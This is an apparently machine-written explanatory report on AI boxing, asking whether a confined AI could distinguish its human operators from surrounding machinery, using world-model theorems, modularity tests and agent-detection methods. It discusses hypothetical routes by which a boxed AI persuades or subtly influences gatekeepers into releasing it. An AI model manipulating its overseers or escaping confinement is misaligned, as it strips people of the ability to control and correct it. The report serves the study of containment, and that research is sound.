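# How an AI in a sandbox could tell its human operators from the hardware around it, and what that means for boxing arguments

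## What an AI in a box can observe, and why it matters what it can tell apart

AI boxing is the practice of running a capable AI system inside a confined computing environment, called a box or sandbox, that limits what the system can observe and affect. So far it has been proposed more often than carried out in full. Information passes between the system and its surroundings only through channels, which the designers left open deliberately or by mistake. At least one channel usually leads to a person. An operator is a human who reads the system's outputs and supplies its inputs or its score, and a gatekeeper is an operator who can release the system. Everything else that responds to the system does so mechanically, including memory, error handlers and programs that score its work. This report calls all of these "hardware", even when they are software.

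A boxing argument claims that confinement would, or would not, keep a capable AI from affecting the outside world against its makers' wishes. Such arguments often depend on whether the AI can tell its operators from the hardware, a question the people making them don't address.

### Two streams and three hidden sources

Text or numbers arrive, text or numbers leave, and the system has to infer everything else. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, reduce the interface between a system and its surroundings to two finite sets: the actions that the system can output and the observations that it can receive. There is no further set for who sent what. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the loop that runs over such an interface. The surroundings are in some state, the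 system receives an observation that may reveal only part of that state, it outputs an action, the state changes, and another observation arrives. The running record of observations and actions is the history:

h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

In Zhu's version the system receives its task ready-made, but it must work out from the history what kind of environment it is in.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by scoring what they do, usually treat whatever a system cannot change at will as part of its environment. The environment therefore includes both the memory cell that holds a score and the person who typed the score in. The standard formalism has only this one boundary, between system and environment, so it does not separate operators from hardware.

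Take, as an example to carry through everything that follows, a program on a sealed computer. At each step it outputs one message and receives a reply, which consists of a line of text and a score between 0 and 1. Three sources produce the replies:

- An error handler catches messages that are too long or contain forbidden characters. It returns "invalid input" and a score of 0.
- An automatic grader takes messages that answer set problems in arithmetic and compares them with an answer key. It returns "correct" and 1, or "incorrect" and 0.
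- A human operator reads all the other messages on a screen, types a line in reply and enters a score by hand.

The program cannot observe any of the three. A reply has no field for the sender, so if the operator types "incorrect" and enters 0, the reply is identical to the grader's.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical system called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which outputs text to a screen in a sealed room. An operator in the room types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues note that an automated reward-giver could replace the operator for simple tasks, but they keep the human for tasks that nobody knows how to score by program, such as judging an argument or a research agenda. Replacing the human with a program would not change the format of the system's inputs, so the system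 could detect the change only from their content, through which replies follow which messages.

### Predicting the next reply

A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict what it will observe, given what it does. The term is also used more loosely. Zhu finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. For the program in the box, a full world model would give the probability of every possible reply and score after any message the program might send next. It need not list the things that produce the replies. For example, "A message with a forbidden character is followed by 'invalid input'" can be part of a world model even though it doesn't mention an error handler.

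The score in the example is a reward, a number that the system receives and was built or trained to make large. Building and training can produce quite different programs. A program built to maximise reward predicts which message will score best and sends it. Training uses past scores to change a program's internals so that it becomes more likely to send messages like those that scored well, and the resulting program may not calculate anything about scores.

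A system can hold several candidate world models at once and shift its confidence among them as replies come in. Its probability for a hypothesis before it takes some evidence into account is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives several equivalent forms, of which the one in odds is the easiest to use:

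posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose that the program has two hypotheses about whatever answers its greetings. Either the source varies its wording, or it repeats itself. The program gives "varies" a prior of 0.2 and "repeats" a prior of 0.8, which makes odds of 1 to 4. It sends the same greeting twice and gets two differently worded replies. A varying source would do that 90% of the time. A repeating source would do it 10% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes adds a line count. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 4:

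P(varies | evidence) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If a second, independent pair of replies is also mismatched, the odds rise to 81 to 4, or about 95%. If the second pair matches instead, the odds return to 1 to 4.

The program has now learned something about its surroundings, but not whether they include a person, because a machine that picks greetings at random from a long list also varies its wording. If the person and the random machine split the prior of 0.2 evenly, each hypothesis starts at 0.1. Both predicted the mismatch with probability 0.9, so each rises to about 0.35, and the odds between them stay at 1 to 1 however many such pairs arrive. Bayes' rule separates hypotheses only where they give different probabilities to something the program observes, so the program would need evidence of that kind to tell the person from the random machine. It would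 also need a hypothesis that predicts how a person replies.

Cohen and colleagues meet that last requirement by giving some prior weight to every world model in an enormous class, which could be the class of all computable functions. To get each model's posterior weight, their system multiplies the prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the whole history, then divides by the weighted average of that probability over all the models. The proof that the system's predictions approach the truth requires the true environment, including the operator, to be in the class. The system's designers call it "not remotely tractable", and nobody can run it, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Bayes' rule is still a useful standard for how far a history supports a conclusion, even for a trained network that doesn't carry out this calculation.

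### The box that holds and the box that fails

One simple argument for boxing is that an AI that doesn't know humans exist can hardly plan to deceive them. Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, an article about testing machines for consciousness, describes boxing as stopping the AI both from getting information about the world and from acting outside a set domain. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives reasons to think that such ignorance does help. A good psychological model of humans makes it much easier to hide activity from people, find the loopholes they overlook and manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant also think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human text and video. But full ignorance is hard to secure, because, as they point out, even abstract puzzles carry some information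 about whoever designed them. In the running example, the choice of arithmetic problems gives the AI a little evidence about whoever chose them.

The opposite argument is that the box fails because the system will find the people and persuade them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, presented it as a dialogue in 2002. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its original programmers. The other answers that an AI beyond human level would convince them to let it out, however good the hardware, because "humans are not secure." The first speaker insists that a gatekeeper can always say no, and Yudkowsky tested this claim in a role-playing game between two people.

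Closing the channel altogether would end the dispute. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI is safe but useless. A box worth building has outputs that somebody reads or acts on, so the argument from ignorance has to hold even when an operator receives those outputs.

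Both arguments rest on assumptions about operators and hardware. In the argument from ignorance, the system's world model never represents the operator as a separate thing, and the system cannot steer what it does not model. The second claim is substantial and needs its own defence.

The argument from persuasion, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue, starts with an AI that is already talking to its programmers, and the only open question is what it can get them to do. The program in the running example has three sources, and only one of them can be persuaded. If the program sends a plea for release that is too long, it gets "invalid input" and 0. If it submits the same plea as the answer to a sum, it gets "incorrect" and 0. Before it can persuade anyone, its messages must somehow come to suit the one source that could act on them.

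How much an AI has to work out from inside the box depends on what it already knows. A program that has only ever exchanged messages inside the box knows almost nothing about what is outside. A language model trained on a large part of what humans have written could assign a high prior to "a person is typing this" before the first reply arrives.

### Representing, learning, needing

Whether a system can tell operators from hardware is really three questions, and different evidence bears on each:

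1. Does the system represent operators separately from hardware?
2. Could it learn to, from what reaches it?
3. Does it need to, in order to affect them?

Whether the program in the box represents its operator depends on what is inside the program now. To show that it does, an investigator would have to find a part of its world model that tracks the operator and that the program uses to predict the operator's replies but not the grader's. Accurate predictions would not be enough, because a large enough table of messages and replies would predict just as well.

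On learning there is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any system which does reasonably well at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their method is to offer the system a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. What it does first reveals which one it treats as more achievable, and from enough such choices an outsider can reconstruct the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the reconstruction is at most

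√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals that the system can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible system. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 for sequences of 201.

The proof assumes that the system observes the full state of its environment and never acts at random. The first assumption fails for a boxed program, which observes replies but not their sources. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but the bound for systems that randomise is looser and holds only when the failure rate is below one half.

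Richens and colleagues also show that if a system aims only at the immediate result of its next action, one can infer nothing about the environment's probabilities from its performance, even if that performance is perfect. A program that picked each message only for the next score might therefore not need a world model. This exception would not cover the design by Cohen and colleagues, which has "myopic" in its name but plans over all the steps of an episode.

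Applied to the box, these theorems imply that any program with broad competence over many steps must carry accurate information about which replies follow which messages, including the operator's replies. They do not show that the program separates information about the person from information about the machine. Richens and colleagues also note that an imperfect system, or one that plans over a limited horizon, need not have learned about rare events. If the operator answered one message in a thousand, at random, and the grader answered the rest, the program could do well at nearly every goal while holding almost no information about the operator.

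An example from the same paper suggests that an AI may not need to tell people from hardware to get a person to act. A maintenance robot must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. In the formal statement of the goal, the engineer is a state to reach, and the alert is an action to take there. The robot does well if it picks whichever course is more likely to succeed. It can send a person to repair a machine even though nothing in its goal marks the engineer as different in kind from a charging point.

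The program in the box could influence its operator without any hypothesis about who is there. If the operator unknowingly gives slightly higher scores to messages that open with thanks, training on those scores will produce a program that says thank you, and its messages will then appeal to the operator's goodwill. If this influence can become strong enough to matter, the argument from ignorance fails even for a system that really is ignorant, and a box could fail without the deliberate persuasion that Yudkowsky's dialogue describes.

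Kumar and Garrabrant see a related pressure in the way people develop AI systems. Designers who reject outputs that look wrong, then rebuild the system and try again, select for outputs that get past them, even if no version of the system models a human. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker and less worrying than the pressure inside a system that models the people who check its work.

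## What a model built only from inputs and outputs contains

From the record of messages and replies, one could build three different predictive models, and only one of them is a model of the surroundings. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish them by what goes in and what comes out:

- The environment channel runs from actions to observations. For the program in the box, it gives the probability of every sequence of replies, for any messages that the program might send.
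- The agent channel runs from observations to actions. It gives the probability of every sequence of messages, for any replies that might arrive. It describes the program, and "agent" here means only the system that acts.
- The joint process has no input. It gives the probability of each transcript that the program and its surroundings will actually produce together.

A world model in the usual sense is a model of the environment channel. Zhu makes a similar division between a policy, which predicts the next action, and a forward model, which predicts that action's result. Zhu treats both as conditional distributions derived from one joint distribution.

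Predicting each channel requires different information about the past. Suppose every tenth message the program sends is a greeting. Predicting its next message requires knowing how many it has sent since the last greeting, but that count doesn't help predict the operator's replies. The operator's mood helps predict the replies, but not the program's messages if the program ignores that mood.

### One environment, however many sources

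Baltieri and colleagues define the states of a model through its predictions, without assuming anything about what lies behind the observations. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state of the environment channel if

Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions. The causal state is the least that one can remember about the past and still predict as well as from the complete record.

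In the running example, the error handler and the grader treat a given message the same way every time. If the operator also forgets everything between messages and answers each one with fixed probabilities, every history leads to the same predictions, so the environment has only one causal state. The whole model is then a table with a row for each message and a probability for each reply. The handler, the grader and the operator appear in it only as patterns among the rows.

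If the operator has a memory, and replies curtly after an insult until the program apologises, there are two causal states, one for histories with an insult the program hasn't apologised for and one for all other histories. The extra state exists only because of the operator, but it is defined as a set of histories, not as a part of the surroundings. A machine with one bit of memory following the same rule would produce the same two states.

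The model therefore treats the operator and the hardware as one environment. It predicts perfectly without separating them, so this is not a defect. Any further division has to come from structure within the model or from something the predictions do not require.

### A routine makes the model smaller

The full environment model covers every sequence of actions, including those the system will never carry out. Baltieri and colleagues use a hidden coin that shows 0 or 1 to illustrate how much difference this makes. The system can either "reset" the coin, which tosses it again, or "hold" it, which leaves it as it is. After either action, the system receives a reading of the coin from a sensor that errs with probability η < 1/2.

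If η = 0.1, each reading of 1 during repeated holds multiplies the odds that the coin shows 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. If the odds start even and every reading is 1, the probability that the coin shows 1 rises to 0.9, then 0.988, then 0.9986, and the probability that the next hold gives another 1 rises from 0.82 to 0.890 to 0.899. Each length of run gives a different prediction, and a run can be any length, so the full environment model has infinitely many causal states.

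Baltieri and colleagues then connect the coin to a simple controller that repeats a fixed routine. It resets, holds once, and holds a second time only if the first hold gave a reading of 1. Because it never holds more than twice in a row, only five situations arise. The controller is about to reset, about to hold for the first time with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 that the coin shows 1, or about to hold for the second time with that probability at 0.988 or 0.5.

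| What the model covers | Causal states |
|---|---|
| The environment, under any sequence of actions | Infinitely many |
| The controller | 3 |
| The controller and environment together | 5 |
| The environment, under the controller's own actions only | 6 |

The sixth state in the last row collects every question about an action the controller would not take at that point. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a restricted environment model like this one has at most one more state than the joint process.

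A boxed program with a narrow routine could be in the controller's position. Suppose it sends nine sums and a greeting, over and over, and the operator always returns the greeting. A model of this routine alone predicts every reply the program will ever receive, but it contains nothing about how the operator would answer a question, a threat or a plea for release. The part covering the operator would be the same if a recording returned the greetings. The program predicts well without distinguishing its operator from anything else, as the argument from ignorance requires.

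But this supports the argument only while the routine lasts. Training usually involves trying new messages, and each new kind of message adds to what the restricted model has to cover. The formal restriction is also fragile, because it excludes only actions whose probability is exactly zero. If a program picks its messages at random, with some tiny chance of each, the restriction doesn't reduce the model at all, even if the program would take centuries to send its first plea.

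Baltieri and colleagues point out that before asking whether an internal state is a belief, one has to ask which channel the state belongs to. An investigator who inspected the program and found no trace of the operator might have been looking at a compact model of the routine. That finding would not show what the program would represent once its behaviour changed.

### When a model splits into parts

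A single environment model may still have separable parts. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, give conditions under which a large predictive model breaks up into smaller ones that feed into each other. They start with a list of variables, some visible and some hidden, and look for the smallest group that could be a module of its own. A group qualifies if its present hidden state, together with its future inputs, screens off the past. They measure any failure of this condition as

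Σ_t I[future outputs and states ; past inputs, outputs and states | present state, future inputs]

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the sum is zero, the group works as a module. The remaining variables must also run without any input from it. The procedure removes that module, repeats the search on what remains, and stops at a group that it cannot divide, which Boyd and colleagues call "prime".

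The paper's example is a solar-powered Mars rover. The camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation can be separated from the rest of the model first. Battery voltage and temperature cannot be separated from each other, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater depends on the available power. They form one module, and removing it leaves the weather.

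A designer could apply the same test by hand to the error handler and the human operator, running a separate wire from each and recording its output. The handler's output depends only on the current message, so it forms a module with no memory. The operator's output depends on the message and on a hidden state, such as whether the program has apologised, so the operator forms a second module. The two remain separate even if the operator reads the error log and gets irritated by it, because the handler's output is then an input to the operator.

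The split fails if the operator also adjusts the handler. Suppose the operator relaxes the length limit after seeing too many rejected messages. The handler's future now depends on the operator's state, and the operator's state depends on what the handler has rejected. The two are coupled, like the rover's battery and heater, so the procedure returns the person and the machine as one part. This may be the normal case in a real laboratory, where operators constantly adjust the software around a system.

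The program is in a worse position than the designer. The procedure from Boyd and colleagues sorts whole variables into modules and does not split a single variable according to its causes. The program receives only two variables, a line of text and a score, and all three sources affect both. At best, the procedure could separate the lines from the scores, and even that could fail because the operator's mood affects both.

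Feedback causes another difficulty. When the hidden states are unavailable, Boyd and colleagues use a different measure, which they call acausality:

Σ_t I[past outputs ; future inputs | past inputs]

The measure should be zero if the inputs drive the outputs, because a mechanism cannot respond to inputs that have not yet arrived. But if the program sends a thank-you after every high score, past replies carry information about its future messages, and the measure is positive even though nothing in the box has access to future inputs. Boyd and colleagues restrict their results to systems without such feedback and leave it to later work. They report no tests on trained systems, and they note that the calculation may be intractable because it needs probabilities over long histories.

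Even a successful split would not identify the person. An operator who answered from a fixed script would look like a module without memory, as the error handler does, while a machine with a complicated internal state would look more like a person. The procedure finds parts, but whether a part is an agent depends on how it behaves.

A model may also contain unnecessary parts. Boyd and colleagues can delete the weather, power and temperature modules from the rover's model and keep only navigation during the day, when the batteries are full and the reward depends only on position. If every score in the box came from the grader, a designer could likewise delete the operator from the program's model without losing anything that affects the program's score.

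### What broad competence guarantees

The restricted models show how little a narrow system needs to represent, while the theorems about capable agents concern what a system must have learned if it can do many things. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the work on capable agents back to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues consider the theorem much weaker than that statement suggests. In their reading, it shows that a regulator which makes its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and this fixed response counts as a model even if it is the same in every state.

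The theorem requires real predictive information. It assumes full observation and a system that never acts at random. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the system can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities do not change over time, and that at least two actions are available. A human operator can violate two of these assumptions. An operator who never forgets an insult makes some states impossible to return to, and one who gradually loses patience changes the probabilities, unless the description of the state includes the remaining patience.

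The competence requirement is a regret bound, a limit on how far the system falls short of the best possible one. For every goal made of at most n sub-goals,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable probability of success

where δ is again the failure rate.

The extraction works like a series of bets. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the operator answers a greeting, and the true probability is 0.3. The outsider asks the system to greet the operator 20 times and lets it choose between two goals, getting at most r answers or getting more than r. The system's first action commits it to one of them. The outsider then offers the choice again with larger and larger values of r.

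At r = 5, "more than five" has a 58% chance of success and "at most five" has 42%, so a perfect system chooses "more than five". At r = 6, "at most six" has a 61% chance, so the perfect system switches to "at most six". The switch at 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.3. A failure rate of 0.3 would allow a system to make the worse choice at r = 5, but not at r = 4 or r = 6, so its behaviour would give an estimate of either 0.25 or 0.3. Longer series of trials narrow the range.

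Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the goals the agents could handle. The method therefore seems to work under weaker assumptions than the theorem's, at least in a small environment with visible states.

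For systems that act at random, the version of the theorem by Cifuentes needs a failure rate below one half, because a system that tossed a coin between the two goals would reach at least half of the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. For goals of 2n + 1 steps, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L ÷ n) + 2L ÷ 3n + 1 ÷ n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ))

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and sequences of 51 sub-goals, this gives about 0.19, compared with about 0.11 for a system that never randomises.

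The same bound holds when the system cannot observe the true state, even if every state produces the same observation. This is possible because the goals still refer to true states. In the proof, the best policy chooses one of the two goals with its first action and then moves at random until it has passed through the required state often enough, so only the first action shows what the system knows. Cifuentes notes that such a system can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has.

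That detail matters for the box because "get the operator to answer" is a goal about the true state of the surroundings, while "receive a score of 1" is a goal about an observation. Cifuentes points out that if all goals refer to observations, an optimal system may not need to know the underlying world, and leaves open how much of that world one could recover from the system. This applies to a program trained only on its score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a program has learned anything about the sources of its replies beyond what helps it predict them.

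A program that models only its inputs and outputs may still need a good memory of them. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers average regret over tasks instead of the worst case, and treats each prediction as a bet between two outcomes. A system with low average regret can't often choose the wrong bet when the other is much better, so it has to distinguish the histories that call for different bets. When the state is hidden, the system therefore needs something like a belief about it. If a polite request usually succeeds after an apology and usually fails after an insult, a program that does well at such tasks must keep track of which came last. Nayebi also derives a form of modularity for tasks that come in separate blocks. Sums and conversation might be two such blocks, which would give the program some reason to keep information about the grader separate from information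 about the operator.

The guarantees should also hold only for parts of the world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent in a world much larger than itself generally can't be competent at everything, so we shouldn't expect its model to be equally accurate everywhere. For example, a program could predict the grader almost perfectly while barely predicting the operator at all.

### An accurate model without a person in it

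Richens and colleagues note that their proof does not show that the system uses its information about the environment to plan, or what the system could be said to know. The proof also leaves some causal questions open, because when two variables change in the same step, the transition probabilities generally do not determine which one caused the other. A program could therefore meet every goal without any information about whether the operator's line of text influences the score or the score influences the line.

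Requiring an agent to keep doing well after outside changes to its environment is a stronger demand, and it comes closer to separating the sources. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, including which variables influence which. In the box, one change might be a new answer key for the grader, and another might be a stricter operator. To adapt correctly to both, a program would need separate information about how each affects its score.

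The guarantee covers only the variables that influence the score, so it would not cover an operator who only watched. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, which is false of any program whose output can affect its operator. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* cites a 2025 extension to sequences of decisions in which actions do affect the environment. In either version, the program must represent something like "how strictly conversation is scored", which could equally be the setting of a dial on a machine.

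The theorems recover probabilities over states that a theorist has already listed. If the list includes "operator annoyed", the reconstructed table will have entries for it, but the program may represent the situation quite differently internally. A program with a single internal variable that tracks the operator's mood might give each reply the same probability as a program with thousands of small rules about which replies follow which messages.

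*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into each other. Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" partly answers it by giving conditions under which such a translation must exist. If the operator's mood met those conditions, any program that predicted equally well and organised its predictions around variables of that kind would have something that translates into it. This would still be only a variable that predicts replies. To treat it as a person's mood, the program would also need reason to treat its source as something that pursues goals.

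## Telling an agent from a mechanism by its behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people predict things by adopting different explanatory strategies, which he called stances. Under the physical stance, they predict what a thing will do from its makeup and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, they treat it "as if it were a rational agent" and predict that it will do what makes sense given its supposed beliefs and desires. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also describes Dennett's design stance, under which people predict what a thing will do from its design and purpose.

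*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. It calls a thing a device if a direct mapping from inputs to outputs explains its behaviour best, and an agent if a goal does. (From here on, "agent" has this narrower meaning.) A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of the go-playing program AlphaGo picks good moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the board. But "it wants to win at go" is a shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

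AlphaGo is also a machine, so telling agents from devices is not enough to tell people from hardware. If the program in the box learned that one of its sources was an agent, it would still have to find out whether that agent was human.

### Weighing two kinds of description

In the box, the program is the observer, and the system it studies is the source of the replies. The source's inputs are the program's messages, and its outputs are the replies. The calculation has three steps.

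The observer begins with a class of devices. Each device d is a rule that gives a probability to every output after any history, and it has a prior weight w_d. The probability of the observed outputs, if the source is a device, is the weighted average

M_d = Σ_d w_d × P(outputs | inputs, d)

Next comes a class of goals. For each goal u, the observer works out which output would serve it best at every step. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent picks a best output with probability 1 − ε and some other output with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε. If there is only one best output at each step, the probability of the whole sequence comes to

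π_u = 1 ÷ [(A − 1)^m × (T + 1) × C(T, m)]

where A is the number of possible outputs, T is the number of steps, m is the number of mistakes, and C(T, m) is the number of ways to place m mistakes among T steps. With four possible outputs and ten steps, an agent that makes no mistakes gets 1/11, and one that makes two gets 1/4,455. Guessing at random would give about one in a million. Averaging over goals gives M_g = Σ_u w_u × π_u.

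Bayes' rule then compares the two averages. If the observer starts with even odds,

P(agent | history) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices in their class respond only to the last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. In practice, the device model learns a table. It predicts each move in a given situation with probability

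(times the triangle has made that move there + 1) ÷ (times it has been there + 4)

The agent class has only four goals, one for each balloon.

The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln of the probability that each model gave to the path. Lower is better, and a gap of g between the two results means odds of e^g to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
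| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Indirect route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by over 30 million to 1 |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

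(For wall-following, the published posterior implies a gap of 17.24, although the two likelihoods differ by 25.46. The odds in the table use the smaller figure.)

The indirect route is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The balloon it led to was hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule was unlikely to end up there.

The wall-follower is a less clear case. Orseau and colleagues say that a short rule about turning explains its behaviour without supposing that it "wants to avoid walls". But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the agent model was not tested with that explanation.

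In the goal-switching run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent model's score of 30.30 depends on allowing changes of mind, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. With a single fixed goal, the agent model scores 92.14, which is worse than the device's 64.49. An observer would therefore attribute the same path to an agent or to a device depending on whether they thought beforehand that agents might change their minds.

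The random run shows a different limit. A model that gave every move a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than both the agent and device models. But the calculation doesn't include "neither" as an option, so the probabilities of agent and device must add up to 100%, and device gets 92%.

### Twelve replies from the operator

Suppose the operator wants a one-page report and answers each of the program's drafts with one of four stock replies: "shorter", "clearer", "more detail" or "next topic". The program compares two hypotheses about the source of the replies. Under the agent hypothesis, the source wants a good one-page report and gives the most useful reply with probability 0.7. Under the device hypothesis, the source looks up each reply in some table. Because every draft is different, the program has no earlier cases from which to predict the table's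 entries, so it assigns each reply a probability of 0.25.

Twelve replies arrive, and each is the most useful one. The likelihood ratio is

(0.7 ÷ 0.25)^12 = 2.8^12 ≈ 232,000

If the program gave the agent hypothesis a prior of 1 in 1,000, the twelve replies move the odds from 999 to 1 against it to about 232 to 1 in favour, a posterior of 99.6%. The agent hypothesis becomes the more likely one after the seventh reply. With a prior of one in a million, the posterior after all twelve replies is only 19%, but two more would raise it to about 65%.

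All these probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends on several generous assumptions.

One assumption is that the source always picks the most useful reply. A source that picks it 70% of the time should miss three or four times in twelve. Suppose it misses three times, and the agent hypothesis gives each of the other replies a probability of 0.1. The ratio then falls to 2.8^9 × 0.4^3, or about 680, and the posterior to 40%.

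The drafts must also be new to the device model. If the program kept sending the same kind of draft and kept getting "shorter", the table would learn to predict that reply. The formula from the grid world would then give the twelve replies a joint probability of 1/455, and the ratio would be only about 6 to 1. A goal predicts better than a table when it gives the right reply in situations the table has not covered, and a narrow routine includes few of those.

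The program must also have considered the operator's goal as a possibility. If "a good one-page report" is one of 1,000 equally likely goals and the others predict the replies badly, the agent hypothesis loses a factor of about 1,000 in probability before any reply arrives. The program also needs some idea of which reply would serve that goal, which depends on what the operator expects the program to do next.

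Finally, the program must determine which replies to count together. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with its own inputs and outputs. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, treats finding such a system's boundary as a separate problem that must be solved before attributing actions and perceptions to it. In the running example, three sources share one line of text. If the program pooled the operator's replies with hundreds of verdicts from the grader, a device model would fit most of the record almost perfectly, and this could outweigh the twelve replies it fit badly.

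### Changing what an action does

Something can behave by accident as though it had a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently.

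Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. The mouse goes right.

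A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the mouse changes direction. If q drops to 0.1, the real mouse starts turning left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It also starts turning left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because aiming left is then the best way to reach the right-hand square.

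If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial, after the real mouse has settled on its policy and without its knowledge, it also goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate interventions made before a system settles on its policy from those made afterwards, because only the earlier ones reveal whether the system adapts.

Further interventions show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter breaks the link between its position and the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues build these tests into an algorithm that finds which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They prove the algorithm correct under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can change how any variable depends on its causes.

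The program in the box can't meet that last condition, because it can change only its own messages. But those messages are among the effects of the operator's replies. Normally, the program shortens its draft after "shorter" and expands it after "more detail". If it swapped the two responses for long enough, an operator who wanted one page would learn to type "more detail" to get a shorter draft, much as the mouse learns to aim left on very slippery ice. The error handler would keep returning "invalid input". The program would probably get lower scores during the swap, so a program that sought only the next score would have little reason to try it.

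Kenton and colleagues read the approach by Orseau and colleagues as a test of how far a goal compresses the description of a system's behaviour, and they criticise it on two grounds. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal cannot make the description shorter. The mouse's choice between left and right takes one bit to describe, whether or not the mouse has a goal. The test also relies only on what a system actually does, so it may misclassify something that succeeds by accident, like the rock, as an agent.

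Both criticisms weaken somewhat as the record of behaviour gets longer and more varied. A single right turn is weak evidence of an agent, but few reactive rules would lead a system through a maze to the same balloon from many starting points. However, even a long record can't establish what the system would have done in circumstances that never arose, and the causal definition depends on that.

### A thermostat, a script and a grader under repair

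The thermostat is a standard borderline case, and Dennett considered it the simplest artefact one could treat as having beliefs and desires. One can describe it by a rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau and colleagues note that the two descriptions are about equally simple. They also predict the same switching on and off, so observing the thermostat does not change the prior probability that it is an agent.

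Kenton and colleagues test the thermostat by imagining its heater replaced with a cooler. An existing thermostat would still switch on the cooler in a cold room and make the room colder, so on their definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent.

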